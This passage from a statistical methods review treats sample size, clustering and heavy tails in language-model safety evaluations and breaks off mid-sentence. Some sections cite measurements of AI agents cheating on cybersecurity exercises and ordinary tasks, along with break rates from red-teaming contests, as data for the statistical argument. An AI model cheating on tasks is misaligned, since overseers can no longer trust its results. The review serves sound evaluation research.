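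Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues for depth over breadth, and repeatedly samples answers to about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories at several temperatures. The argument is strong for a single known prompt, because measuring a 1% failure rate on it takes hundreds of answers. Broadwater treats each answer as an independent trial and warns that this may understate the uncertainty, for instance because of temporary effects on the servers. A more basic problem is that Broadwater wants estimates that "generalize beyond individual test cases", and the number of prompts limits the precision of those estimates, however many answers each prompt receives.

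### The design effect

The same problem arises when an evaluator writes ten versions of one request. The ten prompts form a cluster, a group of observations that resemble one another because they share a source. Let $r$ be the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same cluster, known as the intraclass correlation. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of the $m$ scores in a cluster has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2$, where the second part comes from the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of related prompts. For $n$ prompts in independent clusters of size $m$, the variance of the average is then

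$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision.

If 250 prompts consist of ten versions of each of 25 requests, and $r = 0.5$, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$. The 250 prompts then carry as much information as about 45 independent ones, and the correct standard error is 2.3 times the one that treats them as independent. Writing more versions of the same 25 requests would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed $25/0.5 = 50$.

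Clustering matters just as much when a model has a perfect score. No failures in 250 independent prompts would give a 95% upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate, but with 45 effective prompts the bound is about 6.4%. The evaluator also has to get $r$ from another source, because it can't be estimated from scores that are all the same.

The same formula applies to repeated answers if the answers to each prompt are treated as a cluster, with $r = \sigma_P^2/(\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_G^2)$. For the single model in the table above, $r$ is 0.8, so 50 prompts with ten answers each give the same precision as 61 prompts with one answer each.

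When scores do vary, an evaluator can estimate the error from the data without assuming a value for $r$. The clustered standard error adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(x_i - \bar x)\Big)^2}$$

If the prompts in a cluster all score above average, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If the deviations are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the standard error is close to the usual $s/\sqrt{n}$. A paired comparison uses the differences $d_i$ instead of the scores.

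Survey statisticians have used the design effect for decades. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for language-model evaluations in which several questions share a passage of text, and gives a sample-size formula that allows for clusters. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, which is consistent with the poor coverage that Bowyer and colleagues found on small data sets.

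### Planning by number of sources

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, points out that nobody had checked Miller's planning method against the spread of real evaluation results. Qiu's main test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. These variants share a source, much as rewordings of one harmful request do. A small mathematics model answered the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 from different numbers of templates.

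| Composition of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval, which treats the problems as independent, was about 13.5 points wide in every design, so its coverage fell sharply as the true spread grew. The cluster bootstrap's coverage, which comes from resampling whole templates, was better but still too low with ten templates.

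To correct for this, Qiu estimated $r$ from a pilot on 15 other source questions and multiplied the ordinary standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)r}$. The median $r$ in the pilot was 0.74. For ten templates the factor is 2.77, which raises a standard error of 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. On the three designs with several variants per template, coverage rose to between 93% and 98%. With an $r$ this high, going from five to ten variants per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

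The formula was less accurate at predicting how much more scores would vary with ten templates than with a hundred. It predicted a ratio of 2.77 between the two standard deviations, but the measured ratio was 3.52. Each draw of 100 templates used a large part of a limited pool, so the scores varied less than they would have with an unlimited supply. When Qiu added a finite-population correction, a factor of $1 - t/T$ for drawing $t$ of the $T$ available sources, the prediction rose to 3.49. This correction is appropriate for estimating the average over the pool, but not for generalising to requests outside it.

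The value of $r$ varies widely between benchmarks. Qiu also studied 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where $r$ was only about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random, a much smaller loss than with the mathematics templates. Paraphrases of one request probably behave more like the templates, and different requests within one risk category more like tasks from the same software project, but this is a guess that evaluators should check. Results from three earlier submissions were nearly enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one, so a laboratory that has already run a safety benchmark on older models may not need a separate pilot. Qiu warns that $r$ is specific to each pair of model and benchmark, and the mathematics results come from a single model.

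Qiu names two corrections for small numbers of clusters, CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap, but doesn't test them. CR2 rescales the deviations in each cluster to remove the downward bias. The wild cluster bootstrap builds artificial data sets by randomly choosing clusters and reversing the sign of every deviation in them. Both improve on the plain clustered standard error, but they can use only the clusters in the sample. With five clusters, the simplest form of the wild bootstrap has only 32 possible sign patterns. When Qiu drew all 40 programming tasks from one project, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was zero because there were no other projects to resample. The interval that was widened using an outside estimate of $r$ still had about 95% coverage.

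The widening also failed for one type of score, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Safety evaluators often use a similar score, counting a model as broken if any of several attempts gets through, so the widening may not work for them either.

An evaluator also has to decide which groups count as clusters. Qiu grouped another set of mathematics problems by subject and difficulty, and the formula seemed to show strong clustering, but this disappeared when every draw had the same mix of subjects and levels. Similarly, if a safety test always covers the same 16 policy areas in the same proportions, the choice of areas adds no sampling error. Clustering matters for sources that could have been different, such as the request behind a set of paraphrases.

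### Attempts, runs and scenarios

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested whether instructions stop AI agents from cheating on cybersecurity exercises. The Dreadnode study covers 1,518 individually audited records from 23 tasks, 22 models and three versions of the instructions. The measured tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the stricter instructions. That result is fairly safe, because the drop would still be about 2.1 standard errors if the 22 models' runs on each task counted as a single observation and the 23 tasks were independent. The finding that the stricter wording increased cheating in four models needs more caution, because each of those models has only 23 tasks per version. By McNemar's exact test, at least six tasks would have to change, all in the same direction, for one model's increase to be significant.

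Red-teaming competitions, in which people try to get models to break their rules, produce far larger counts. The AI security company Gray Swan runs such contests and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. In the company's November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, each counted as an attempt, and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be only 0.014 percentage points either side of that rate. But the average participant sent about 1,260 messages, and only 1,179 participants achieved any break. With $r = 0.1$ among one person's messages and equal numbers of messages per person, the design effect would be about 127 and the interval 11 times wider. Unequal numbers would widen it further.

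The overall rate would still be precise, so the bigger concern is what it measures. Suppose participants pursue the same ten harmful goals with two models and achieve the same five with each. If they send 100 messages to the first model and 1,000 to the second, the break rates are 5% and 0.5%. The second model took more effort to break, which is worth knowing, but participants obtained the same harmful results from both. A rate per attempt doesn't measure the share of distinct goals that people achieved, and the sample size for a claim about new goals is ten. Rates in the November contest ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A gap that wide would probably survive a correction for clustering, but the order of models with similar rates might not.

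The tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If that is a 95% interval, about 140 independent runs would give an interval of similar width.

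That isn't enough to rank models with similar scores. Gray Swan reports 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 4.1% for Opus 5.5, but distinguishing those rates with separate samples would take about 580 independent runs per model. Among the leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%. One cheating run out of five in a single scenario adds 0.8 points to a model's average, more than the 0.3-point gap between them.

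Large gaps between models can still be detected with this few independent observations. Faisal reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the lowest-ranked model. The standard error of an average over 25 independent scenarios can't be much more than $\sqrt{0.628 \times 0.372/25}$, or about 10 points, however correlated the results within each scenario are. If scenarios in the same environment always gave the same result, there would be only 11 independent observations and the standard error would be about 15 points. A margin of 29 points either way, about two standard errors, would still leave Gemini 3.8 Flash far above Opus 5.5, but it wouldn't separate Gemini 3.8 Flash from Grok 4.7, which scored 50.9%.

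Because all the models face the same scenarios, a paired comparison could well separate some that these calculations can't. Gray Swan publishes its data by model and environment, so anyone can compute 11 differences for a pair of models, one for each environment, and treat each environment as one observation.

### Families of models

The seven lowest-scoring of the 20 models in the cheating test all come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Models from one developer also form a cluster, because they usually share data, training methods and safety policies, and some are checkpoints (versions saved at different points of the same training). The seven scores should therefore count as fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence that these companies train more honest agents.

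Someone choosing between two particular models needs enough independent scenarios, and whether other models are related to each other doesn't affect the comparison. A generalization about developers, such as the claim that companies which publish their models' weights produce less robust models than companies which don't, treats the developers as a sample. The number of independent observations is then the number of developers or model families, and running more prompts doesn't increase it.

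A permutation test compares the observed difference between two groups with the differences that every possible assignment of the group labels would produce. With three families in each group, there are $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ assignments. Even if all three families in one group outscore all three in the other, that assignment and its mirror image make up 2 of the 20. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 0.10, so the test cannot reach p < 0.05 however large the gap. With four families in each group, there are 70 assignments and the smallest p-value is $2/70 \approx 0.029$.

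The same arithmetic weakens the evidence from charts that plot many models to show a trend, such as larger models being safer. Averaging within families reduces thirteen models from three families to three points. These have only six possible orderings, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value for a rank correlation is $2/6 = 0.33$.

Reducing each family to one average is cautious, but it discards information when models in the same family differ a lot, as they sometimes do. In the cheating test, Faisal reports scores from 8.0% to 19.5% within the Gemini 4 family, and Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, compared with 4.1% for its successor. In Larsen's study, Alibaba's two Qwen models had the same average stability, with the majority label covering 93.8% of answers, but one refused 92.5% of the time and the other 81.3%. The correlation within a family evidently depends on the measure.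 An analyst could in principle estimate it and apply a design effect, but three families are far too few to estimate it well.

For the tracker, the number of developers matters more than the number of models. If somebody had named OpenAI and Anthropic in advance, the probability of both finishing ahead of four other developers under random ordering would be 1 in 15, or 0.067. Picking the two companies after seeing the results makes the evidence even weaker. The tracker better supports the narrower claim that several current OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.7 on tasks like these.

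## Heavy tails in safety scores and what they do to an average

Even when every prompt is independent, a few very high scores can dominate an average. In the invented data set of twenty prompts, one score of 90 made up 70% of model A's total. Scores like A's are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values occur much more often than in a normal distribution. A small sample of such scores will often contain no extreme values, and then the average and its error bar are both too small.

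### Measuring skew and tails

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and excess kurtosis measures how much of its variance comes from extreme values. For a score $X$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they are

$$\gamma = \frac{E[(X-\mu)^3]}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \frac{E[(X-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

A normal distribution has a skewness and an excess kurtosis of 0. If model A scores 2 on 95% of the prompt population and 90 on the other 5%, its scores have a skewness of 4.1 and an excess kurtosis of 15. If it scored 90 on only 1% of prompts, these would rise to 9.8 and 95. Rarer failures make the distribution more skewed, even though they do less harm in total.

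A distribution is heavy-tailed in the strict sense if the chance of a score above $x$ falls off like $x^{-\alpha}$ when $x$ is large, where $\alpha$ is called the tail index. The moment $E[X^k]$ is finite only if $k$ is smaller than $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is at or below 2, the variance is infinite and the ordinary bootstrap fails. When $\alpha$ is at or below 1, the mean is infinite too.

A score with a maximum cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. If scores run from 0 to 1, for example, $E[X^k]$ is at most 1 for every $k$. Most safety scores have a maximum, so infinite moments are rarely the issue. The practical problem is a rare large value in a small sample, which can affect a score from 0 to 100 as badly as one without a limit.

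### A tail that comes from the scale

Some of the tail in a set of scores may come from the evaluator's choice of scale. Suppose a judge's scores $h$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that they have no tail at all. Replace each one with $-\log(1-h)$. The chance that the new score exceeds $y$ is

$$P(-\log(1-h) > y) = P(h > 1 - e^{-y}) = e^{-y}$$

This is an exponential distribution, with no upper limit, a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6. The odds $h/(1-h)$ would instead have a tail index of 1 and an infinite mean. The responses and the judge's opinions of them are the same in all three cases.

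The logarithm can be useful because, if $h$ is the probability of harm, the transformed scores of several independent harms add up to the transformed score for any harm occurring. But the result also depends on the tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite when $h$ is 1. A constant of one in a million makes the worst possible score 13.8, and one in a billion makes it 20.7. Abhishek and colleagues report long tails of log-risk in SHARP, and part of that length therefore comes from the transform. An evaluator who uses such a scale should also show the distribution of the original scores.

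### The chance of missing a rare failure

If a type of failure affects a share $q$ of the prompt population, the chance that $n$ independent prompts contain no example of it is $(1-q)^n$.

| Share of prompts affected | 20 prompts | 50 prompts | 100 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

A sample just large enough to contain one failure on average has about a 37% chance of containing none. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) says that direct evaluation loses resolution for rare events and proposes searching for severe responses instead.

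With graded scores, a sample that contains no failures can make the average far too low and hide how much the scores vary. Model A's true mean is 6.4, but in the 36% of samples of 20 that contain no failure, the average is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0, so the model looks very safe and very consistent. If the ordinary scores varied a little around 2, the interval would be narrow rather than zero-width, but it would still miss 6.4. By direct calculation, the textbook 95% interval covers A's true mean in only 64% of samples. When it misses, it nearly always lies below the true mean. It lies above only when the sample contains five or more failures, which happens about once in 400 samples.

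Heavy tails can easily create a false ranking. If two identical copies of model A each answer a separate set of 20 prompts, there is a 46% chance that exactly one copy shows a failure. That copy's average will then be at least 4.4 points higher than the other's.

### Why the average becomes normal slowly

The textbook interval relies on the average being approximately normally distributed. With 20 prompts, model A's average is far from normal because it can only be 2.0, 6.4, 10.8 and so on, depending on the number of failures, and the first three values account for 92% of samples. The distribution becomes smooth and symmetrical only when the expected number of failures is fairly large.

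The Berry-Esseen theorem limits how wrong the normal approximation can be. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$, and let $\beta = E|X-\mu|^3/\sigma^3$, which is large when extreme values matter. Then for every $z$,

$$\left|P\left(\frac{\bar x - \mu}{\sigma/\sqrt n} \le z\right) - \Phi(z)\right| \le \frac{C\beta}{\sqrt n}$$

This bound shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, give $C = 0.4690$ as valid for every sample size. No constant below 0.4097 can work, and they proved that 0.4097 is enough for very large samples. That result applies only above about $2e^{10^{17}}$ observations, so it makes no difference to safety evaluations.

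For skewed scores, *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities* (Shevtsova, 2011) proves a tighter bound of $0.3328(\beta + 0.429)/\sqrt n$. Model A has a $\beta$ of 4.15, so the bound is 0.34 for 20 prompts and 0.15 for 100. The largest actual errors are 0.24 and 0.12. An error of 0.12 in a probability is large relative to a p-value threshold of 0.05.

The direction of the error also matters. He and Cheng give its leading term as $\gamma(1-z^2)\phi(z)/(6\sqrt n)$, where $\phi$ is the normal density, with a further term for scores on an evenly spaced grid. This assumes the evaluator knows $\sigma$. If they estimate it from the same scores, the leading term becomes $\gamma(2z^2+1)\phi(z)/(6\sqrt n)$, which at the edges of a 95% interval is about three times as large and has the opposite sign. Samples that miss the large scores have both a low average and a low standard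 deviation, so the interval is too short when it is centered too low. For harm scores, the usual mistake is therefore to make a model look too safe.

Kott and Levine (2024), in *Exploring a skewness conjecture*, describe a crude rule of thumb from the statistician William Cochran. The textbook 95% interval is reasonable for positively skewed data if $n > 25\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the skewness. This means about 430 prompts are needed if 5% of prompts produce the 90, and about 2,400 if 1% do. Both samples would contain somewhat more than 20 failures on average, which is probably easier to remember than the formula.

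Even at Cochran's minimum sample size, $n = 25\gamma^2$, the errors are lopsided. The leading term gives intervals that fall entirely below the true mean 4.2% of the time and entirely above it 0.8% of the time. These rates add up to the nominal 5%, so the overall coverage doesn't show the imbalance. Someone who uses only the upper end of the interval as a limit on how harmful the model could be gets a weaker guarantee than they expect.

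### The Bahadur-Savage theorem

A better formula can't fully solve this problem unless the evaluator assumes something about the tail. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no useful test or interval for a mean works for all distributions. Their theorem covers any class of distributions in which every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and mixing two members gives another member. The class of all distributions with finite variance meets these conditions.

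If a test of whether the mean is zero has a false positive rate of at most 5% for every member of such a class, its power is also at most 5% against every alternative. It therefore does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that an interval with 95% coverage for every member must contain any given number with at least 95% probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) concludes that no such method can return intervals of finite length. If the intervals are always finite, their worst-case coverage is zero.

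The proof relies on an extreme value so rare that the sample probably won't contain it. Suppose a population has a mean of 6 and the evaluator runs 100 prompts. Build a second population by replacing one prompt in 10,000 with one that scores 10,006, which raises the mean to 7. About 99% of samples from the second population don't contain the extreme prompt, and those samples look exactly like samples from the first. An interval that covers 7 in 95% of samples from the second population must therefore contain 7 in almost 95% of samples from the first. Making the extreme prompt ever rarer and its score higher raises that to the full 95%, and the same argument shows that the interval must contain 700 or 7 million just as often.

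This is consistent with the central limit theorem. For any single distribution with finite variance, the textbook interval's coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows. But the sample size needed depends on the distribution, and no size is enough for all of them.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by knowing something about the tail in advance. According to *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), the analyst needs to know an upper limit on the variance or some other moment, not just that it is finite. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) relies on a weaker fact, that the scores can't be negative, which lets an evaluator show that a model's mean harm is at least some value. A safety claim usually needs to show that the mean harm is at most some value, and non-negativity doesn't help with that because, according to Chen's notes, the theorem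 also applies to upper limits for non-negative data.

A maximum score solves the problem because very rare extreme values can no longer move the mean much. If no response can score above 100, raising the mean from 6 to 10 requires at least 4.3% of prompts to score 100, and a sample of 100 prompts would miss all of them only 1.3% of the time.

Because a prompt can score as high as 100, a small sample of low scores also can't rule out a much higher mean. Model B in the invented data set scored 6 on all twenty prompts. At the 95% level, those scores are compatible with up to 13.9% of prompts scoring 100, so any valid one-sided 95% upper limit for B's mean must be at least $6 + 0.139 \times 94 = 19.1$. With 100 scores of 6, the limit would have to be at least 8.8.

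Stretching the scale makes this worse, because an upper limit is less helpful when it is far from the typical scores. On the original scale, the limit was about three times B's average. On the logarithmic scale with a constant of one in a million, B's average is 0.062 and the limit would have to be at least 1.98, or 32 times the average.

### An effective sample size that the data can't reveal

Many distributions fall between the easy ones and the hopeless ones. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) describes them with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 (not the tail index), which is roughly the share of the variance that comes from scores of moderate size. The paper calls $n\alpha$ the effective sample size, but this is different from the effective sample size used for clusters. The shortest possible interval with guaranteed coverage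 has length proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{n\alpha}$.

Their definition gives model A an $\alpha$ of 0.05 with 20 prompts, and so an effective sample size of 1, because almost all the variance comes from the rare failures. At 57 prompts, enough for about three failures on average, $\alpha$ jumps to 1. The theory is accurate only up to constant factors, so the exact number of prompts at which it jumps means little, but an effective sample size of about 1 for 20 prompts seems fair for a population like this.

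Hammouda and colleagues also proved that the interval cannot be shortened by estimating $\alpha$ from the data. An interval that is valid for difficult distributions has to be long even when the data come from an easy one. In their example, a rare component supplies about 1.5% of 200 observations, or three on average. A sample can look almost normal and have a small variance even though that component determines much of the true variance. They add that these observations belong to the population, so deleting them as outliers changes the quantity being estimated.

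The simulations used an assumed $\alpha$ of 0.25 throughout. The resulting interval kept its coverage for distributions with a true $\alpha$ of 1, 0.25 and 0.1, but it was wider than the usual Student's t interval, which fell short of its intended coverage as the true $\alpha$ decreased. The evaluator has to choose the assumed $\alpha$ on other grounds, such as earlier evaluations with many more prompts.

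### Error severity in 21 models

The largest published attempt to measure heavy tails in language models concerns factual errors, not harmful requests. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) gave 21 open-weight models 10,000 questions from eight subject areas. Two judge models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, and a third settled larger disagreements. A 0 is correct, a 2 is a substantive mistake such as the wrong year for a major event, and a 4 is a largely invented answer, such as a court case that never happened.

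Wang fitted five types of distribution to each model's errors. A stretched exponential, $e^{-(\lambda m)^c}$, fitted best for 13 models, a power law with an exponential cut-off for four, and a plain exponential for the other four. No model's errors followed a pure power law, the type with a tail index. The data have only eight error levels and a maximum of 4, so they couldn't show infinite moments anyway. Wang uses "heavy-tailed" only to mean that the tail falls off more slowly than an exponential.

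The main statistic comes from earthquake research. If $N(m)$ is the number of errors with severity at least $m$, then above some threshold $m_{\min}$

$$\log_{10} N(m) = a - b\,m$$

A small $b$ means a heavy tail. With $b = 0.6$, the number of errors falls by a factor of 4 for each extra point of severity, and with $b = 1.25$ it falls by a factor of 18. The estimates ranged from 0.595 for DeepSeek-V3.2 (95% interval 0.582 to 0.609) to 1.250 for Mistral-Small-24B (1.063 to 1.454). The second interval is 14 times as wide because it is based on 41 errors, compared with 5,548 for the first.

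This comparison has a serious flaw because Wang let the fitting procedure choose a separate threshold for each model. It chose 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.0 for Mistral-Small-24B, so DeepSeek's slope describes all of its errors, while Mistral's describes only its worst ones.

The flaw affects the paper's main example, which contrasts DeepSeek-V3.2 with Ministral-14B. Both models are wrong on 58.6% of questions, but DeepSeek's slope is 0.655 and Ministral's is 1.122, so DeepSeek should have the heavier tail. Yet in Wang's table of error rates, both models make about 4,260 errors per million questions at severity 3 or above, and Ministral makes more at 2.5 or above (18,291 against 11,028). Applying Wang's formula to those rates with the same threshold for both models gives nearly equal slopes of 0.81 and 0.80 from severity 1.5, and 1.19 and 1.18 from severity 2. From severity 2.5 upwards, the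 slopes differ by 0.19, which is about the standard error of the difference.

#### The count of 85 pairs

Wang's main result is that, with human scores, 85 of the 210 pairs of models have error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but 95% intervals for $b$ that do not overlap. With the judge models' scores, the count is 31.

The human ratings are far too few to show that 85 pairs of models match in accuracy but differ clearly in slope. Three people rated 519 answers from 15 models, about 35 per model, and 15 models form only 105 pairs. By Wang's own formula, the standard error of $b$ is at least $b/\sqrt{nr}$, where $n$ is the number of scores above the threshold and $r$ is their reliability, 0.85 for the human ratings. The human-based slopes run from 0.72 to 1.27. Even if all 35 of a model's answers scored above the threshold, the interval would run from 0.46 to 0.98 for the lowest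 slope and from 0.81 to 1.73 for the highest. Even these two intervals overlap, so the expected number of clearly different pairs is zero.

If fifteen identical models had slopes near 1, sampling error alone would spread their estimated slopes over a range of about 0.6, roughly what Wang found. Wang also mentions 186,521 answers with human scores, but the appendix cited for them contains only results from judge models. The slopes in the main example are presented as based on human scores, but they are identical to those in a table of judge-based results.

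The 31 judge-based pairs are better supported, though the varying thresholds affect them too. With one threshold for all models, the count is 22 at severity 1.5, 38 at 2, 27 at 2.5 and only 2 at 3. Models with similar error rates probably differ in how severe their errors are. Comparing the number of errors at severity 3 or above gives more direct evidence. Fisher's exact test, corrected for multiple comparisons, separated 58 pairs on that measure.

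#### Judges who disagree about the tail

All of these counts depend on judge models that often disagreed. The intraclass correlation between two judges' scores for the same answer was 0.374, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average of two judges' scores had a reliability of 0.545, and single human raters reached 0.66.

The judges and human raters disagree most about high scores, which matter most. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges gave 2.5 or higher to every answer that a human rater did, but the human agreed with only 18% of the judges' scores in that range. Most of the tail in that pilot was therefore judge error. Wang argues that this doesn't affect the ranking because the excess harshness isn't specific to particular models. But in a separate check of answers that the judges scored 2, a human considered the score far too harsh for 15% to 55% of answers, depending on the model.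 Merging the nine score levels into five also changed the ranking by $b$ so much that its correlation with the original was only 0.16.

#### A correlation that changes sign

Wang also reports that larger models have heavier tails, but this result depends on the threshold. Across the 14 dense models (those that use all their parameters for every word), the rank correlation between size and $b$ was −0.56. With a fixed threshold of 1.5, the correlation was +0.84, which would mean that larger models have lighter tails. Wang's explanation is that large models make fewer small slips but a larger share of their remaining errors are fabrications, so the two thresholds describe different parts of the distribution.

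That explanation is testable because it predicts a negative correlation at any high threshold. Wang's table of error rates, from an earlier run with 4,000 questions per model, is detailed enough to recalculate the slopes.

| Threshold for the slope | Correlation between size and $b$ | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen separately for each model | −0.56 | Wang |
| 0.5 for all | +0.79 | Wang |
| 1.5 for all | +0.84 | Wang |
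| 2.0 for all | +0.1 | Recalculated |
| 2.5 for all | +0.7 | Recalculated |
| 3.0 for all | +0.3 | Recalculated |

The correlation isn't negative at any single threshold applied to all the models. In the earlier run, the procedure chose 3.0 for five of the six smallest models and 0.5 for two of the largest, and slopes are much lower at 0.5. The negative correlation therefore seems to come from the choice of thresholds. It is also weaker than Wang's p-value of 0.006 implies. That value fits the −0.69 found in the earlier run, but a correlation of −0.56 across 14 models gives a p-value of about 0.04.

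A slope also doesn't measure how often severe errors occur. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, made errors of severity 3 or above on 6.3% of questions, compared with 0.3% for Llama-4-Maverick. That twentyfold difference is more useful for choosing a model than either slope.

In a further planned test, Wang predicted severe errors on hard questions from the slope on easy ones. The predictions came within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models and were too low for 17. Hard questions raised the number of errors at every severity, and the slope couldn't show by how much.

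### What 50 or 100 scores can show about a tail

Thousands of questions per model still left this much uncertainty, so we can learn very little about the shape of a tail from a few dozen prompts. Ministral-14B's errors of severity 3 or above occurred on 0.43% of questions, so a sample of 100 would have only a 35% chance of containing at least one.

The precision of an estimated slope or tail index depends on the number of scores above the threshold, not the total. With $k$ such scores, the standard error is roughly the estimate divided by $\sqrt k$. The top tenth of 100 scores is ten scores, so an estimated tail index of 2 has a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 3.2. That interval includes values that imply an infinite mean and values that imply a finite variance. With 50 scores, the top tenth is only five, and the standard error is 45% of the estimate.

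A lower threshold includes more scores, but also more ordinary ones, which may follow a different pattern, as they did in Wang's data. *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) shows that the resulting bias can't be ignored. A dependable interval for the tail index has to allow for the largest plausible departure from an exact power law, and the analyst has to assume a limit on that departure. The same difficulty applies to the extreme value methods used for tail measures.

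Sample skewness is also misleading, because it can't exceed $(n-2)/\sqrt{n-1}$ whatever the population looks like. This limit is 6.9 for 50 scores and 9.8 for 100. If one prompt in a thousand produces an extreme score and the rest score the same, the population's skewness is 32. Most samples of 100 from that population would have a skewness of zero and pass Cochran's rule.

A small sample can reveal a heavy tail but can't rule one out. A single score of 90 among 2s shows that the textbook interval is unreliable, but the interval may still be unreliable when all twenty scores are near 2, because the sample may have missed a rare failure. Histograms, normality tests and comparisons of fitted distributions have the same limitation, because they are based only on the scores in the sample.

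An evaluator with 50 or 100 scores can show how much the result depends on the tail by reporting the largest score's share of the total and the average without that score, while keeping the full average as the main result. A type of failure that the sample missed could still affect up to 5.8% of the population with 50 independent prompts and up to 3.0% with 100, according to the upper bound for pass/fail scores. If the average is 6 on a scale from 0 to 100, unseen failures with the maximum score could add about 5.5 points to the true mean with 50 prompts and 2.8 with 100. Failures that neither sample contains could therefore reverse the ranking of two models whose averages differ by less than that.

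## Significance tests for a difference between two models, with matching effect sizes

On the invented data set of twenty prompts, one standard test gives a p-value of 0.93 and another gives 0.00004. The first is no evidence of a difference between models A and B, and the second is very strong evidence that A is more robust. Both calculations are correct, but the tests have different null hypotheses, so an evaluator needs to choose the test that matches the claim, preferably before seeing any scores. The evaluator should also report an effect size that matches the test, to show how large the difference is.

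### Tests for models that answer the same prompts

Model A scored 2 on nineteen of the twenty prompts and 90 on the other, and model B scored 6 on all twenty. The differences $d_i = x_{A,i} - x_{B,i}$ are −4 nineteen times and 84 once. A positive difference means A did worse.

The paired t-test has the null hypothesis that the mean difference in the prompt population is zero. It divides the average difference by its standard error:

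$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n} = \frac{0.4}{19.68/\sqrt{20}} = \frac{0.4}{4.4} = 0.09$$

Under the null hypothesis, $t$ follows Student's t distribution with $n-1 = 19$ degrees of freedom, provided the average is close to normally distributed. That gives p = 0.93. The 95% interval for the mean difference runs from −8.8 to 9.6 points, so these data are not enough to show which model is more harmful on average, or that the two are equally harmful.

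In a paired t-test, a single extreme difference raises both the average difference and its standard error. If every difference were zero except for one bad response from A, $t$ would equal 1 and p would be 0.33, so A would not be significantly worse however bad that response was.

The sign-flip permutation test uses the same average but doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the models are interchangeable, swapping their labels on a prompt turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, and both values are equally likely. The evaluator computes the total for all $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 combinations of signs and counts how many are at least as far from zero as the observed total. The nineteen 4s add up to at most 76, so they can't cancel the 84, and every total is at least 8 away from zero. The observed total is exactly 8, so every combination is counted and p = 1.0.

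Strictly, the test's null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) explains that the test is exact for that hypothesis. For the weaker hypothesis of a zero mean, it is valid only in large samples from a population with finite variance. Rare severe failures make the differences asymmetric, so the test is not guaranteed to be exact in a small safety evaluation.

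The sign test looks only at which model scored lower. Its null hypothesis is that each model is equally likely to have the lower score on a random prompt, leaving out ties. A had the lower score on 19 of 20, so

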